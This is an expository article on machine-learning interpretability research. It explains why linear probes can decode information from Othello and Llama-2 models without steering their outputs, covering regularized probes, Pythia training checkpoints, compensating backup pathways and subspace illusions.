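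The researchers then edited the activity so that the probe would read a different board. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own. Suppose a move is legal only because it would trap one particular white piece, and a researcher changes the activity so that the probe reads this piece as black. If the network uses the board, it should stop predicting that move and start predicting any moves that the altered board allows. Edits like this could control the network's predictions in at least some situations. A general disturbance might make the network predict illegal moves, but would be unlikely to produce moves that fit a board the experimenter chose.

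*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why linear probes had failed. The network plays both sides in turn, and its activity encodes whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The original probes had been trained to classify pieces as black or white. The pieces of the player about to move are black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so a piece's colour depends on a combination of ownership and turn, like the exclusive-or code that a linear classifier can't decode.

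Linear probes worked when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", and adding or subtracting the probes' directions was enough to control the network's predictions. The network was using a simple format that the researchers had missed with their first choice of categories. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes could read the board with labels like these, even in a network with a single layer.

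### Birth years, and probes that fail to steer

Language models provide another positive case. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in a model's activity that predicted which number it would give for facts such as a person's year of birth. Moving the activity along one of these directions shifted the model's answer accordingly. The edits had large side effects on other quantities, which suggests that some of the directions represent large or small numbers in general. In the largest model, the side effects were much smaller than the intended effect.

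Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used the same kind of data to ask why some probes decode well but fail to steer. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of people born in the twentieth century, each followed by "was born in 19", and examined which decade the model predicted. For each test they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. They replaced the first person's activity along a direction v with the second person's:

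h′ = h₁ + (h₂·v − h₁·v)v.

If the model uses v for birth years, its prediction for the first person should move toward the 1980s.

They compared ordinary probes with *regularized* ones, whose training includes a penalty for large weights. If the activities along a set of directions don't correlate with one another, the weight that a probe gives to each direction is

weight = covariance with the birth year / (variance + λ/n),

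where n is the number of examples and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the activity along one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the birth year. Another direction barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.0001 by chance. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1. If λ/n is 0.1, the first weight hardly changes, but the second falls to about 0.001. An ordinary probe can therefore point mostly along directions where almost nothing happens in the network.

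| Direction in Llama-2-7B | Typical error after the exchange |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.7 decades |
| Ordinary probe | 3.7 decades |
| Regularized probe | 2.7 decades |
| Direction trained to steer | 2.5 decades |

The errors are square roots of the mean squared errors that Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues report. The ordinary probe had no effect, although it fitted the birth years better than the others. The regularized probe did almost as well as a direction the researchers found by searching directly for the best steering effect, and the two directions were only 26° apart. Someone who tried only the ordinary probe might have concluded that Llama-2-7B doesn't use the birth-year information in this layer. Control was still far from complete, since even the best direction left the prediction about 25 years off.

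In Llama, testing on new names would have revealed the problem with the ordinary probe, since its error rose more than sevenfold. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial random process, an ordinary probe decoded held-out examples with about a tenth of the regularized probe's error, and steering with it still had almost no effect on the output. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty strength by how well the probe steers the output. Their proof covers probes that predict a continuous quantity, but most probes predict categories.

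### Readable before causal?

A network might carry information for some time before it learns to use it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested this on six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. For each model, Xun used eight of the copies that the developers had saved during training and released. In every model, a probe could identify the target variable almost perfectly by step 1,000 of 143,000.

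Steering along the probe's direction showed little sign of a real effect at any stage of training. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect on the answer fell within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. About two of the 48 should fall outside that range by chance. Of the five that did, four went the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the one helpful effect was gone by the next saved copy of the model.

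According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but in these experiments they mostly never became causal. This is unsurprising early in training, when the larger models could barely do the tasks. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers distinguished the correct labels well, but steering still had no effect, even at other strengths. The model may have relied on different information, or the probe may have found a direction that is useful for decoding but not for steering, as the ordinary probe did for birth years.

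Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found something closer to the opposite order in two Pythia models. They studied 12 concepts, such as part of speech, and calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along each probe's directions. Sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the concepts in one model and 9 in the other. They calculated sensitivity without changing the activity, so the result doesn't show that a larger edit would steer the model. But it weakens the case for a general rule that networks first store information and only later come to depend on it.

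### Backups and idle pathways

An intervention may have little or no effect because the rest of the system compensates for it, as with the two halves of the mouse's premotor cortex. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda, who removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Later parts of the network made up for some of the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. The Othello network may also have backups, since there are hints that it has more than one way to find legal moves near the end of a game. Elazar and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their main experiment by editing the last layer, after which only the word prediction remained.

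The opposite error is also possible, because an edit can change the output through a pathway that is normally idle. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for faces and −1 for houses, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both, but if it were 1, the network would output "face". The network normally distinguishes faces from houses by another route.

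A researcher now tests the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) by exchanging activity along it between a face and a house, as in the birth-year experiment. The house pattern is (−1, 0) and the face pattern is (1, 0). Their components along v differ by 1.41, so the exchange adds (1, 1) to the house pattern and gives (0, 1). This turns on the second unit, and the network answers "face". The second unit alone changed the answer, although only the first carried information about the picture, so the result can be mistaken for evidence that the network uses v to recognise faces.

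In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. For the example above, both sides could accept the simpler check of whether the edit gives any unit a value it never has on ordinary inputs.

Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues say they limited the risk by copying only values that occurred in the second person's activity. That doesn't rule it out, because in the example the value along v also came from a real face. Their regularized probe protects against it better, because it gives no weight to a unit that is always 0 and so has no covariance with the category. A search for the strongest steering effect might well select that unit. The small angle between the regularized probe and the direction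 trained to steer is therefore some evidence that the birth-year edits worked through a pathway that Llama normally uses.
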